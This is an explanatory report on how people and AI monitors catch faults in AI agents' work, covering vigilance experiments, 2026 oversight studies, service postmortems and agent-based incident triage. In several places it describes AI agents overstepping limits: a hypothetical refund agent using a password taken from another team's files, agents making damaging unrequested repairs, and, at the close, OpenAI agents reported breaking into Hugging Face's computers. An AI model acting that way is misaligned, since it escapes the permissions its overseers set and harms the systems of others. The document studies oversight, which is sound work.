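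Most of the systems were also much less autonomous than current AI agents. The floor robots followed mapped routes, and the sepsis model produced a score that a nurse and a doctor both considered before anyone acted on it. An agent that issues refunds may finish the task before anyone checks its work.

Support staff therefore have a harder time noticing errors than janitors and sorters do. A janitor can see a puddle and a sorter can see a missed milk jug go by, but no one at the company sees a misdirected refund go out. To give support staff similar visibility, the company would have to regularly show them a sample of finished refunds, including ones nobody had complained about.

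The number of systems per person also matters. Herrmann reports that plant operators doubted whether a supervisor in charge of a series of robot workstations would know enough about any one of them to judge its warnings. An engineer responsible for several hundred agents is in much the same position and, like Waymo's assistants, may end up handling only the cases that the software flags for help.

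The problem of local fixes probably carries over to software, where they are easy to make. An engineer can add a line to the refund agents' instructions, or write a program that keeps difficult emails away from them, and the fix may stay in place long after the engineer has left. Unlike a sorter's extra effort, though, these fixes are stored in files that other people can find. The company could keep a list of them and occasionally switch them off in a test copy of the system to see how the agents perform without them.

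## Experiments on people checking the work of AI agents

In experiments, researchers can measure how many faults people miss by planting the faults or using cases with known answers. Psychologists have done this since the 1940s, and in 2026 two research groups did it with people checking the work of AI agents.

### Watching a machine that usually works

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth imitated their work with a large clock face whose pointer moved in short, regular jumps and occasionally made a double jump. People typically watched it for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump. After half an hour, they missed noticeably more. Radar operators became about 10% to 15% less efficient after half an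 hour, and the air force shortened their shifts. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Automation can do most of the monitoring, but people may then stop checking it. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested this with 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. The participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four meters. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, and the participants had to catch the ones the software missed. For half the participants, the software caught the same number in every ten-minute period, either 14 or nine. For the other half, it switched between 14 and nine from one period to the next.

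People whose software kept switching in reliability were catching over 80% of its misses after the first 40 minutes. People with consistent software caught far fewer throughout, and it made no significant difference whether their software caught 14 malfunctions or nine. Consistency seems to have made people inattentive even when the software performed poorly. When the researchers turned the software off for the last 20 minutes, the people used to consistent software improved but never caught up with the others.

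A later paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), reports that the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. It also reports that people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software was consistent. Complacency therefore depended on having something else to do, as an on-call engineer nearly always has. But the researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so some of the neglect came from following instructions.

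Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation also removes the practice people need to step in. Someone who takes over a failing process needs the skills to control and diagnose it, and those skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. By the same argument, an engineer who hasn't processed a refund by hand for a year will be worse at judging whether an agent did it properly.

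Bainbridge, quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020), also thought that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A loss of 10% to 15% doesn't justify so strong a claim. The argument about fading skill is more plausible, but how fast skills fade is unclear. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people alternated between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes of automation and showed no significant loss when they went back to manual work. Such short breaks would hardly erase a skill, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after months of automation.

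### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people who could write at least basic Python complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent, which wrote the code. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before they handed in each task, the code had to pass a set of automatic tests. The researchers warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

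The researchers controlled what the agent produced in each of the six tasks. In two, the code was correct. In another two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the tests. In the last two, it had a visible failure, where the tests failed and a comment explained why. Participants readily identified the visible failures, as expected, since they couldn't continue without passing the tests.

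They fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The rate varied greatly between defects.

| Silent defect in the agent's code | Fixed by |
|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes into one booking | 1 of 12 |
| Dropped gym members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Kept the wrong request when someone joined a waiting list twice | 5 of 11 |
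| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different classes | 6 of 12 |
| Ignored refunds when adding up a member's bill | 9 of 12 |

Participants' confidence gave almost no indication of which defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish missed defects from fixed ones either. Participants spent 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on fixing it.

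Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that checkers need to know the work itself, and that experience delegating it to agents doesn't make up for lacking that knowledge.

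Few of the misses happened because participants ran only the compulsory tests. They did more in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they only made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 cases they examined a specific risk, and in 35 of these the check produced evidence of the defect. Five times they didn't recognise what the evidence meant, and four times they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In the billing task, an effective check was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. Testing a cancelled charge was also reasonable, but it would not have revealed the defect.

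A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced that second sequence, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds, an engineer who has just dealt with an outage will check the next odd refund carefully but may relax after a single normal one.

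The measure counts the planted defects that people fixed but ignores the time they spent doubting correct code, so a checker who suspected everything would score well. One participant also said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth more effort. That person might have checked real payments more thoroughly.

### Answers that look well researched

A programmer can rerun code to check it, but checking an agent that has spent several minutes browsing websites usually means reading its record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and lists its steps with explanations and screenshots.

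In the initial study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right figure. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

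The study then compared three ways of summarising the agent's record: a flowchart of its steps; a short text with links to the evidence; and a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met or not, together with the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants often said they accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows a reasonable process clearly while hiding a mistake within one step.

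For the final study, the researchers built the list into a new display that linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants took 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one, but with so few people, the statistical range for this effect included zero. Their overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful gain.

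The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which they had rejected with the old display. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display. The researchers suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement caused this rise. They based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got one.

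A company that buys a better dashboard could easily make this mistake. Its engineers would probably like the dashboard, work faster and feel surer of their decisions, while missing as many faults as before. The company could discover the problem only by testing them on cases with known answers.

### What one scientist caught that the agents had not

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message from three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which totalled more than 50 active hours. One scientist directed a lead agent and four specialist agents, which ran the X-ray equipment, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and plotted the results.

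An AI model later identified 392 corrected errors in the messages. The scientist caught 57, the lead agent 176 and the specialists 159. The scientist's share was 20% in the first session, 9% in the second and 18% in the third. Agents caught 19 of the 21 errors traced to the scientist, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

The scientist tended to catch errors that were visible in the results but not in the code. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed a setting that should have let the agents place measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The scientist saw that the plotted positions still fell on a 0.05 mm grid and asked why, and a specialist agent then found and corrected the fault. The scientist also noticed measurements drifting towards the wrong crystal structure, and angles that the software had calculated from images with no valid peak.

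The records can't include an error that everybody missed, so these figures aren't detection rates. Between 32% and 41% of the corrections changed only what someone believed and required no repair. The identification of errors is also uncertain, since a human annotator who checked samples of the AI model's reconstructions confirmed between 62% and 86% of them. There was only one scientist, an expert in the subject who was steering the work.

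Still, the grid example shows how a person can add something when agents are already checking each other. The scientist had an idea, independent of the agents, of what the plot should look like, much as a copier technician knew how a particular machine normally behaved. The participants who accepted the aquarium prices mostly had only the agent's account.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is a way of measuring how well someone separates faulty cases from sound ones. Flagging a faulty run is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and flagging a sound run is a false alarm. Anyone can get more hits by flagging more readily, but this also produces more false alarms. Gaube and colleagues describe human monitoring in these terms, as collecting evidence until there is enough to justify intervening. To get more hits without more false alarms, the checker needs better evidence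 or more skill at reading it.

The results also depend on the base rate, the share of runs that are faulty. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and ten of them are faulty. A monitoring system flags 80% of the faulty runs and 5% of the sound ones. That gives eight true flags and about 500 false ones, so about one flag in 63 is correct. Checking every flag at three minutes each takes about 25 hours, or more than three eight-hour shifts, and two faulty runs still go unflagged.

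In this example, nearly all the work comes from false alarms. Cutting them from 5% of sound runs to 0.5% would reduce the checking to about three hours. Raising the hit rate from 80% to 100% would add only two true flags a day and barely change the workload.

The example also assumes that whoever checks a flag reaches the right conclusion. If engineers recognised real faults as rarely as the Python programmers fixed silent defects, they would find about three of the eight. They might also be less patient than the programmers after 60 false flags in a row. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes network security analysts in a similar position, sorting through large numbers of mostly false alerts in a monotonous job that requires sustained attention. The Duke nurses received a much smaller share of false warnings, since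 about one in five of their high-risk warnings was correct.

People are also worse at spotting things that are rare. In a laboratory search similar to baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when fewer than 1% did. In the example, only 0.1% of runs are faulty, but half the answers in the final display study were wrong and a third of the Python tasks had silent defects. The same people would therefore probably catch a smaller share of faults on a live service than they did in these studies. This problem gets worse as agents improve, because faults become rarer.

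### Planted faults, breaks and selective review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. They list about two dozen remedies, such as planting known errors, enforcing breaks, rotating staff and reviewing an agent's work in batches. Their position paper doesn't test these remedies, but the experiments in this section give some indication of which might work.

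Planted faults are the most promising option, mainly because nothing else measures how often a company's staff miss faults. The company could put fake faulty refunds into the review queue and count how many of them its staff catch. It can't get the miss rate from confidence, time spent or the number of complaints. The planted faults would also make faults more common, which should help staff spot the real ones.

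If staff catch 16 of 20 planted faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The choice of faults affects the result even more. Staff would appear to catch 75% of faults if a manager planted only ones like the ignored refunds, but 8% if the manager planted only ones like the merged classes. The planted faults should therefore resemble ones that have caused trouble. Staff also need to know that the company is planting faults and that it won't use the scores to punish them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

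Planting faults may also improve people's checking if they learn what they missed. After the first three Python tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They chose better checks and understood the results better, but didn't check more often. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. Participants' confidence stayed about the same, even though they had just seen their mistakes.

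The case for breaks rests on older research. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment in which people responded to signals more slowly as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on, and an interruption after 40 minutes improved their times. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. These results favour short periods in which reviewing is a person's only job and someone else answers the alarms. They apply less clearly to reading logs, which is more varied than watching a dial.

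Moving engineers to a different deployment every week may keep them alert, but unlike breaks, it also stops them from learning what is normal for any one deployment. Rotating them between kinds of work on the same system would probably be better. An engineer could spend a morning a month processing refunds by hand, which would also address Bainbridge's worry about lost practice. The short laboratory sessions can't show whether a morning a month is enough.

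Selective review focuses checking on runs where faults are more common or more harmful. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily runs involve large payments and include five of the ten faults. With the same flagging rates, staff would get four true flags and about 25 false ones, which would take about an hour and a half to check. They would catch half as many faults as before in about 6% of the time. The other five faults would go unexamined, so this makes sense only if the company can accept errors in small payments.

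Reading a random sample of runs is a poor way to find rare faults, but a reasonable way to detect a large rise in the fault rate. If staff read 100 runs a day, which takes five hours, the sample will contain no faults on about nine days in ten. But if a bad release raised the share of faulty runs to 2%, the next day's sample would have about an 87% chance of containing at least one. Staff must still recognise the fault, and it would help to work out the right refund from the customer's order before looking at what the agent did.

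### How far on-call engineers resemble these participants

Most of the people in the 2026 experiments were programmers or users of AI agents, in sessions lasting about an hour or a little more. None was looking after a system they had known for months. Unlike them, maintenance staff can compare a strange run with last week's, ask a colleague, or see that three customers have complained about the same thing. They may also care more, because the customers are real.

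Maintenance engineers also have disadvantages compared with the participants in these studies. The Python programmers had the full requirements in a window beside the code, while an engineer looking at a refund may have no written statement of what the customer was owed. The participants in the final display study had about five minutes for each answer and no phone calls to interrupt them. They also knew they were supposed to look for errors, while an engineer who restarts a slow service at night is looking for whatever made it slow.

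The effect of programming skill suggests that companies may be giving the checking to the wrong people. On-call engineers know the servers and the billing connection, but support staff usually know the refund rules better and might well catch more misdirected refunds if they had the agents' records and time to read them. A company could test this fairly easily by planting the same 20 faults in the records each group checks.

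## What people, alarms and AI monitors caught in live services

Records of services in daily use are the best evidence of how long a real fault survives when nobody knows it is there, and of who eventually notices it. Tests with planted faults only measure how many errors a person misses in an hour or so.

### One agent service over eight weeks

*When Errors Become Narratives* covers a personal assistant that the independent researcher Wei Wu built and has run on a single Mac since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs handle tasks such as collecting articles and notes, summarising them with AI models, and sending the results to the user over WhatsApp or Discord. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu recorded 22 failures that lasted from 13 hours to 60 days while every automatic indicator stayed green.

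The service had 4,286 automated code tests and 827 checks on its configuration and operation, but a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures. The first sign was often a vague complaint, for instance that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived.

In a failure that lasted 13 hours, the agent recorded a finished task in HEARTBEAT.md, a file that the underlying software reserved for another purpose. Any text in that file triggered an instruction for the model to answer with a fixed code word when nothing needed attention, and another program removed the code word from outgoing messages. The user therefore got no replies, although every program worked as designed.

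In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking a backup to an external disk. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results, and Wu's procedure recorded these as normal. An on-call engineer could easily make the same mistake by treating an empty error log as normal.

Wu included only failures that had already got past the tests, which may have stopped many other faults before anyone was affected. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show that the tests were useless, and it doesn't conflict with the study of cloud services in which automated monitors reported most incidents.

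The estimate also comes from only one system. Wu, the paper's author, owned and operated it and was probably an unusually attentive reader. Wu classified the failures with help from Claude, which also drafted the paper, and nobody independent checked the classification. The record excludes any failure that was still silent in June, so some may have lasted much longer than 60 days.

### From an error message to a news digest

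One of the 22 failures shows why somebody had to read the output. Every night, a job looked for themes across about 290 notes. An AI model picked out the interesting points, and a second step combined them into a digest. One night, text the service had copied from the web contained a malformed character, so the program failed while writing its request to the model and sent only part of it. The receiving software correctly rejected the request with "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

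The job's logging function printed error messages to the same output that the next step read as findings, so they filled up the list. The model that was supposed to find themes in the list wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models). No such crisis had happened, but the service sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

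Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" and counts four among the 22. In another, an alarm message stayed in the chat history, and when the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing a security setting on the computer. Wu fixed the digest with several safeguards, the most important of which was a single operator that sent error messages to a separate output.

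Readers could catch the false digest only if they knew enough about Hugging Face to doubt it. Similarly, when a refund agent emails a customer that the bank is delaying the refund, support staff who read the email will see nothing wrong unless they know that the billing system returned an error.

### Breaking a system to test its alarms

For months, 67 of Wu's checks passed without testing anything. The software looked for each check's code under a particular name in a settings file, but these checks had theirs under a different name, so they ran an empty instruction and passed. Wu discovered this when a newly added check still passed after Wu deliberately broke the thing it was meant to protect.

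Wu now tests every new check by planting the fault it should catch, confirming that the check fails, and undoing the damage. This is the software counterpart of putting fake faulty refunds into a review queue. Wu also staged 16 kinds of damage, ten copied from known incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu added more checks to fill gaps that the exercise exposed.

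An alarm can also fail to reach a person because of faults along the route. When the program that carried the service's messages went down, a quiet-hours rule silenced the alerts, including emergency ones. A second program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking whether the restart had worked. An engineer can find such faults only by testing the whole route, including whether the phone rings.

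Planted faults test only for the kinds of problem somebody has thought of. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have caught them. They would have fully caught none, but might have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had considered that kind of failure. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. On this evidence, a mature set of checks is good at preventing old faults from recurring but gives little protection against new ones.

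### Automating the reader

Wu then tried to automate the job of the person who reads the output, using a two-stage monitor described in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026). In the first stage, five fixed rules check for signs seen in past incidents, such as error codes in a digest or headings with nothing under them. If a rule matches, an AI model judges the text in the second stage. The model must quote the exact words it flags, and the software discards any flag whose quotation doesn't appear in the text.

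Wu had 24 labelled incidents by then, and the monitor could not have detected 16 of them because they left no evidence in the text. A job that never ran, for example, produces no digest. Only three incidents were fully detectable, and five were partly detectable.

On prepared examples, the rules caught all six bad texts based on past incidents and wrongly flagged none of four sound ones. But they missed all four examples of new kinds of fabrication, such as an invented conference acceptance. Wu had written the rules from the same past incidents, so the six catches show only that the rules worked as intended. The AI model might do better on new kinds of fabrication, but it normally reads a text only after a rule has flagged it.

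The monitor's first live run produced a false alarm about star ratings, which are supposed to be repetitive. Wu fixed that and ran the monitor for 26 days without letting it affect anything, then for 12 recorded days with its alarms switched on. It flagged nothing. Wu had written down in advance how to treat such a result, and so reported the monitor's live accuracy as undefined instead of claiming it had raised no false alarms.

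By early October, the monitor had still flagged nothing, although Wu had noticed two errors in August. A nightly digest contained a made-up label for a source's credibility and had moved a social media post into a more trustworthy category. None of the five rules could have caught either error, and Wu added a sixth that same day.

The monitor also had ten silent failures up to August. It once read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact article and reported that the article was cut off, because the extract ended mid-word. The setting meant to switch on its alarms wasn't connected to anything. The monitor's ordinary operation didn't fully reveal any of the ten failures, and people found most of them by reading its code and reports sceptically.

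Wu later used the same method on the rest of the service, asking what each check would report if the thing it protected had already failed. One critical alert was supposed to go off when no AI model was available, but it searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert had passed its test because the test supplied the phrase.

In another case, nearly all the citations in the nightly digest came from a single month because the program was sampling from one end of its archive. Wu's repair came with 22 tests, which all passed, but the repair had only moved the sampling to the other end. The tests checked that the mechanism ran, but not which months the reader would see. Wu discovered this by rereading the digest.

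### Faults that Claude's users reported first

Unlike Wu's service, which had one attentive reader, Anthropic's has millions of users. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse. The first, from 5 August 2025, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. The second, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third began at about the same time and sometimes made the software drop the most likely next word.

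At first, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were misdirected. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A fault in one request out of 125 barely changes an average, but someone who sends hundreds of requests a week will probably run into it.

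Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell the early complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on the day of the load change, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

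Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that scores only the final answer gives full marks to an agent that makes a mistake and then corrects it, but a user watching the agent work sees the mistake. Privacy rules also limited what engineers could read, and a company can't simply drop those rules because they protect customers. But it can make it easy for customers who complain to attach the conversation, which gives engineers an example they are allowed to read.

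Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a similar wave of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change to Claude Code | Purpose | What went wrong | In place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Users found it less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | Cheaper, faster restarts | It cleared reasoning at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things | 26 March to 10 April |
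| An instruction to write less | Less wordy answers | Worse code | 16 to 20 April |

The second change contained an ordinary programming error, but it got through several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the error in most sessions, and it affected only people who returned to a session after more than an hour. Engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the error when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

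The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. A 3% drop appeared in one evaluation only when engineers removed the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who had already blamed some errors partly on the instruction to be short and concise, and whose workaround improved the output.

The first change was different because Anthropic's tests had detected the loss. They showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which the company judged a good trade-off, but users disagreed. A better alarm would not have helped, because the company needed to know how much quality customers were willing to give up for speed. Support staff who read complaints are well placed to learn this.

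Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples ultimately made the repairs possible. But companies are most likely to publish a postmortem when customers have already complained in public, so these two postmortems, like Wu's collection, probably exaggerate the share of detected problems that people notice. They are better evidence that complaints can contain information that a company's tests lack, even when that company made the model.

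### AI agents that watch for trouble

Some companies now have an AI monitor look at alarms first. An AI monitor is an AI model that watches the logs or behaviour of a software system or of another AI. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* describes how the company replaced its code storage system after the number of changes per day had grown more than tenfold. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes a paragraph of that post about agents that Anthropic's engineers call "superfans". Each superfan is a Claude agent with its own chat channel and a single software component to watch. It looks for anything strange in the component's measurements and logs, like an engineer "who has nothing better to do than to refresh charts".

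Anthropic kept its ordinary alarms, but reports that the superfans notice subtle and new problems, and that the alarms look crude by comparison. Its paragraph on the superfans doesn't give the number of problems they found, how many of their warnings were false, or what they missed. The idea is sensible because a superfan gains something like the copier technician's long familiarity with one machine, but the claim that it works well is still the company's own.

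The team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses an AI agent to work out whether each alarm is real, what broke and who is affected (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*). At 2.33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because answers from a model were stalling halfway. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, linking each claim to the query behind it. The on-call engineer read it and decided what to do next.

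The agent has 107 playbooks and opens only the one that matches the alarm. It can read the team's cloud accounts but not change them, and 96.9% of its actions only read information. When a judgement is uncertain, the system asks models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

In another incident, a model seemed to be short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. An engineer could have made the same match, but probably not across dozens of accounts on a weekend night.

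These figures show that the agent is fast and does little that could directly cause damage, but not how often it is right. The Sunday diagnosis left two possible causes, a software bug or a change in capacity. Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections by engineers and thousands of completed runs, but these don't give an error rate, because one correction may apply to many runs and a wrong diagnosis that nobody questions doesn't get corrected.

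Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, has the same gap. Claude is the first responder when the system that builds and tests the company's code fails. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and Malhotra says it isn't always right the first time. In the opening example, about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude found the cause, a setting that someone had switched on that morning, but only after a colleague had noticed that the tests were missing.

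Both teams have kept enough records to measure accuracy by comparing the agent's first diagnosis with the cause engineers eventually found. Their articles also promote products their companies sell, and a poor result would be awkward publicity.

### Watching the service and watching the agent

All of these monitors look for software problems such as crashes, delays, errors and bad output. Monitoring an AI agent's conduct means checking whether it did only what people had allowed. Suppose a refund agent can't get into the billing system and uses a password it found in another team's files. The refund goes through, the customer is happy and the graphs show no problem. A superfan watching the billing system might detect an unusual login, but only if it had a record of which logins the agent was supposed to use.

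Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several ways of monitoring its models' conduct, including automatic review of how staff use Claude Code, checks on the code changes that Claude proposes, and "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage". The last presumably means staff noticing odd behaviour while they work. It is the closest to what maintenance staff could offer, and it depends on their knowing that odd conduct is worth reporting even when nothing has broken.

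Safeguards on conduct can also be missing without causing delays or error messages, so an engineer watching for those would have no reason to check the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an example. The way to detect a missing filter is to send a test request that the filter should block.

### When the responder makes things worse

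Kiro's agent investigates and leaves the decision to an engineer, but Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should also fix what they can and page a person only for something truly new. Companies set their alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers too often, so they ignore many weak signs, such as an error rate that is acceptable but different from last week's. An agent could in principle read every line of the logs. Tane sells a product that does this kind of work, so the article should be read with caution, but its argument about thresholds is sound.

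In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects agents to repair many faults successfully. But he fears that an agent facing a fault it can't repair will try anyway and make things worse, rather than recognise the problem and call a person, as Tane assumes. He also fears that people will join only after several failed attempts. They will then have to understand the original fault, the agents' changes to the system and the agents themselves, which may still be making changes. Hochstein also cites the July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face as evidence that agents pursue goals in ways people don't expect.

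Hochstein's post predicts such an incident but doesn't document one. Wu's service offers some small-scale support for the prediction. Wu wrote a program to correct differences between the intended and actual settings, and it caused three incidents before Wu restricted it to reporting the differences. On another occasion, the service went through five "fixes" for a problem that needed only one file copied. Wu thinks an AI collaborator is especially prone to this because it matches symptoms to plausible repairs so quickly.

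Read-only access, as at Kiro, removes most of the danger that Hochstein describes. An agent's confident but wrong diagnosis could still persuade a tired engineer to make the damaging change. Where agents can make repairs, the on-call engineer needs a quick way to withdraw the agents' permission to make changes, and should have practised using it. Otherwise the engineer may restart a server while an agent is shutting it down.

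Congdon gives the fullest reply in favor of automation, arguing that people can't read the volume anyway, while agents can watch everything at all hours and investigate several explanations at once. Congdon built a prototype that watches a system closely after each change. An agent reads the code and writes a monitoring plan, ordinary software carries it out, and an agent investigates anything the software finds before passing it to a person. This gave cleaner results than having an agent watch continuously, and cost far less. A monitor like this might have connected the jump in complaints about Claude with the load change on the same day. But Congdon publishes no accuracy figures.

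The reply about volume is strong when nobody would otherwise check the flags. Consider again the company whose monitoring flags eight of each day's ten faulty runs and about 500 sound ones, too many for staff to check. Suppose an AI monitor checks the flags first and correctly dismisses 95% of the false ones, but wrongly dismisses two of the eight true ones. Staff then get about 31 flags, which take roughly an hour and a half to check. They see six of the ten faults instead of eight, which most companies would reasonably accept.

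Staff would struggle to find the two faults the AI monitor dismissed. If they read 20 of the 477 or so dismissed flags each day, they have only about an 8% chance of finding at least one of the two faults. Planting known faults among the flags would show much sooner what kinds of fault the monitor dismisses.

### Learning what normal looks like

Copier technicians learned mostly on routine calls how a healthy machine behaved. If agents handle the routine alarms, on-call engineers will see mainly the cases that agents couldn't resolve, and will have little to compare them with. Their skills may also fade, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general. Congdon's prototype found faults in systems that Congdon had "zero understanding of". When such a monitor escalates a problem it can't resolve, the engineer on call may know as little about the system as Congdon did.

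The current monitors depend heavily on what people learned before the monitors existed. At Anthropic, one of Claude's guides is a 617-line file for investigating one kind of bug. Malhotra built it by working through a real incident with Claude, and it contains every step Malhotra normally takes. Kiro's agent likewise started with years of written procedures and notes on past incidents. An engineer who joins next year can read these files but may have few chances to find out where they are wrong.

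Agents also write new guidance. At Anthropic, Claude records the cause and repair of each incident in a file of lessons, which it reads before the next investigation. At Kiro, the agent drafts playbooks and engineers review them, much as expert technicians reviewed the tips in Eureka. Somarouthu admits that the system's lesson collector once accepted whatever text was pending. A wrong lesson could mislead every later investigation, so reviewers need to know the service well enough to spot one.

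Investigation records that include each query and each rejected explanation are better teaching material than most apprentices have had. A new engineer could work through dozens of past incidents in a week, including kinds that occur only once a year. But like the technicians' war stories, these records are about problems, so they teach little about an ordinary day.

*Your On-Call Rotation Needs an AI-Literacy Prerequisite Before It Pages Anyone* (2026) recommends the traditional method of having engineers new to AI features spend their first month on call alongside someone who knows those features. It also recommends a display that shows within 30 seconds whether any of an agent's tools is failing, since engineers who can't tell will pass every alarm to the AI team. Both are a practitioner's proposals and aren't backed by a trial. Shadowing also works only while the experienced colleague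 still investigates some alarms by hand.

Tane suggests a two-week test that could also serve as practice. An agent posts its diagnosis of a noisy alarm before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often an engineer concludes something the agent didn't. The comparison would be fairer if the engineer wrote down a diagnosis first, because an engineer who has just read a plausible diagnosis is likely to agree with it. That order would also give the engineer some practice.

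Wu's remedy is to spend 30 minutes a week reading the service's output as a user would, without doing any programming. Wu reports that, for another two months, these readings continued to catch more than the automatic checks did. The refund engineer could do the same with refunds that nobody had complained about. At three minutes each, the engineer could read ten a week, which is far too few to find a rare fault but adds up to more than a hundred ordinary refunds in three months.

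## What AI incident reports show about who noticed and who acted

An engineer who reads a few refunds a week might also come across an agent doing something nobody had allowed. OpenAI staff found agents doing this in May, June and early July 2026, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. Later in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

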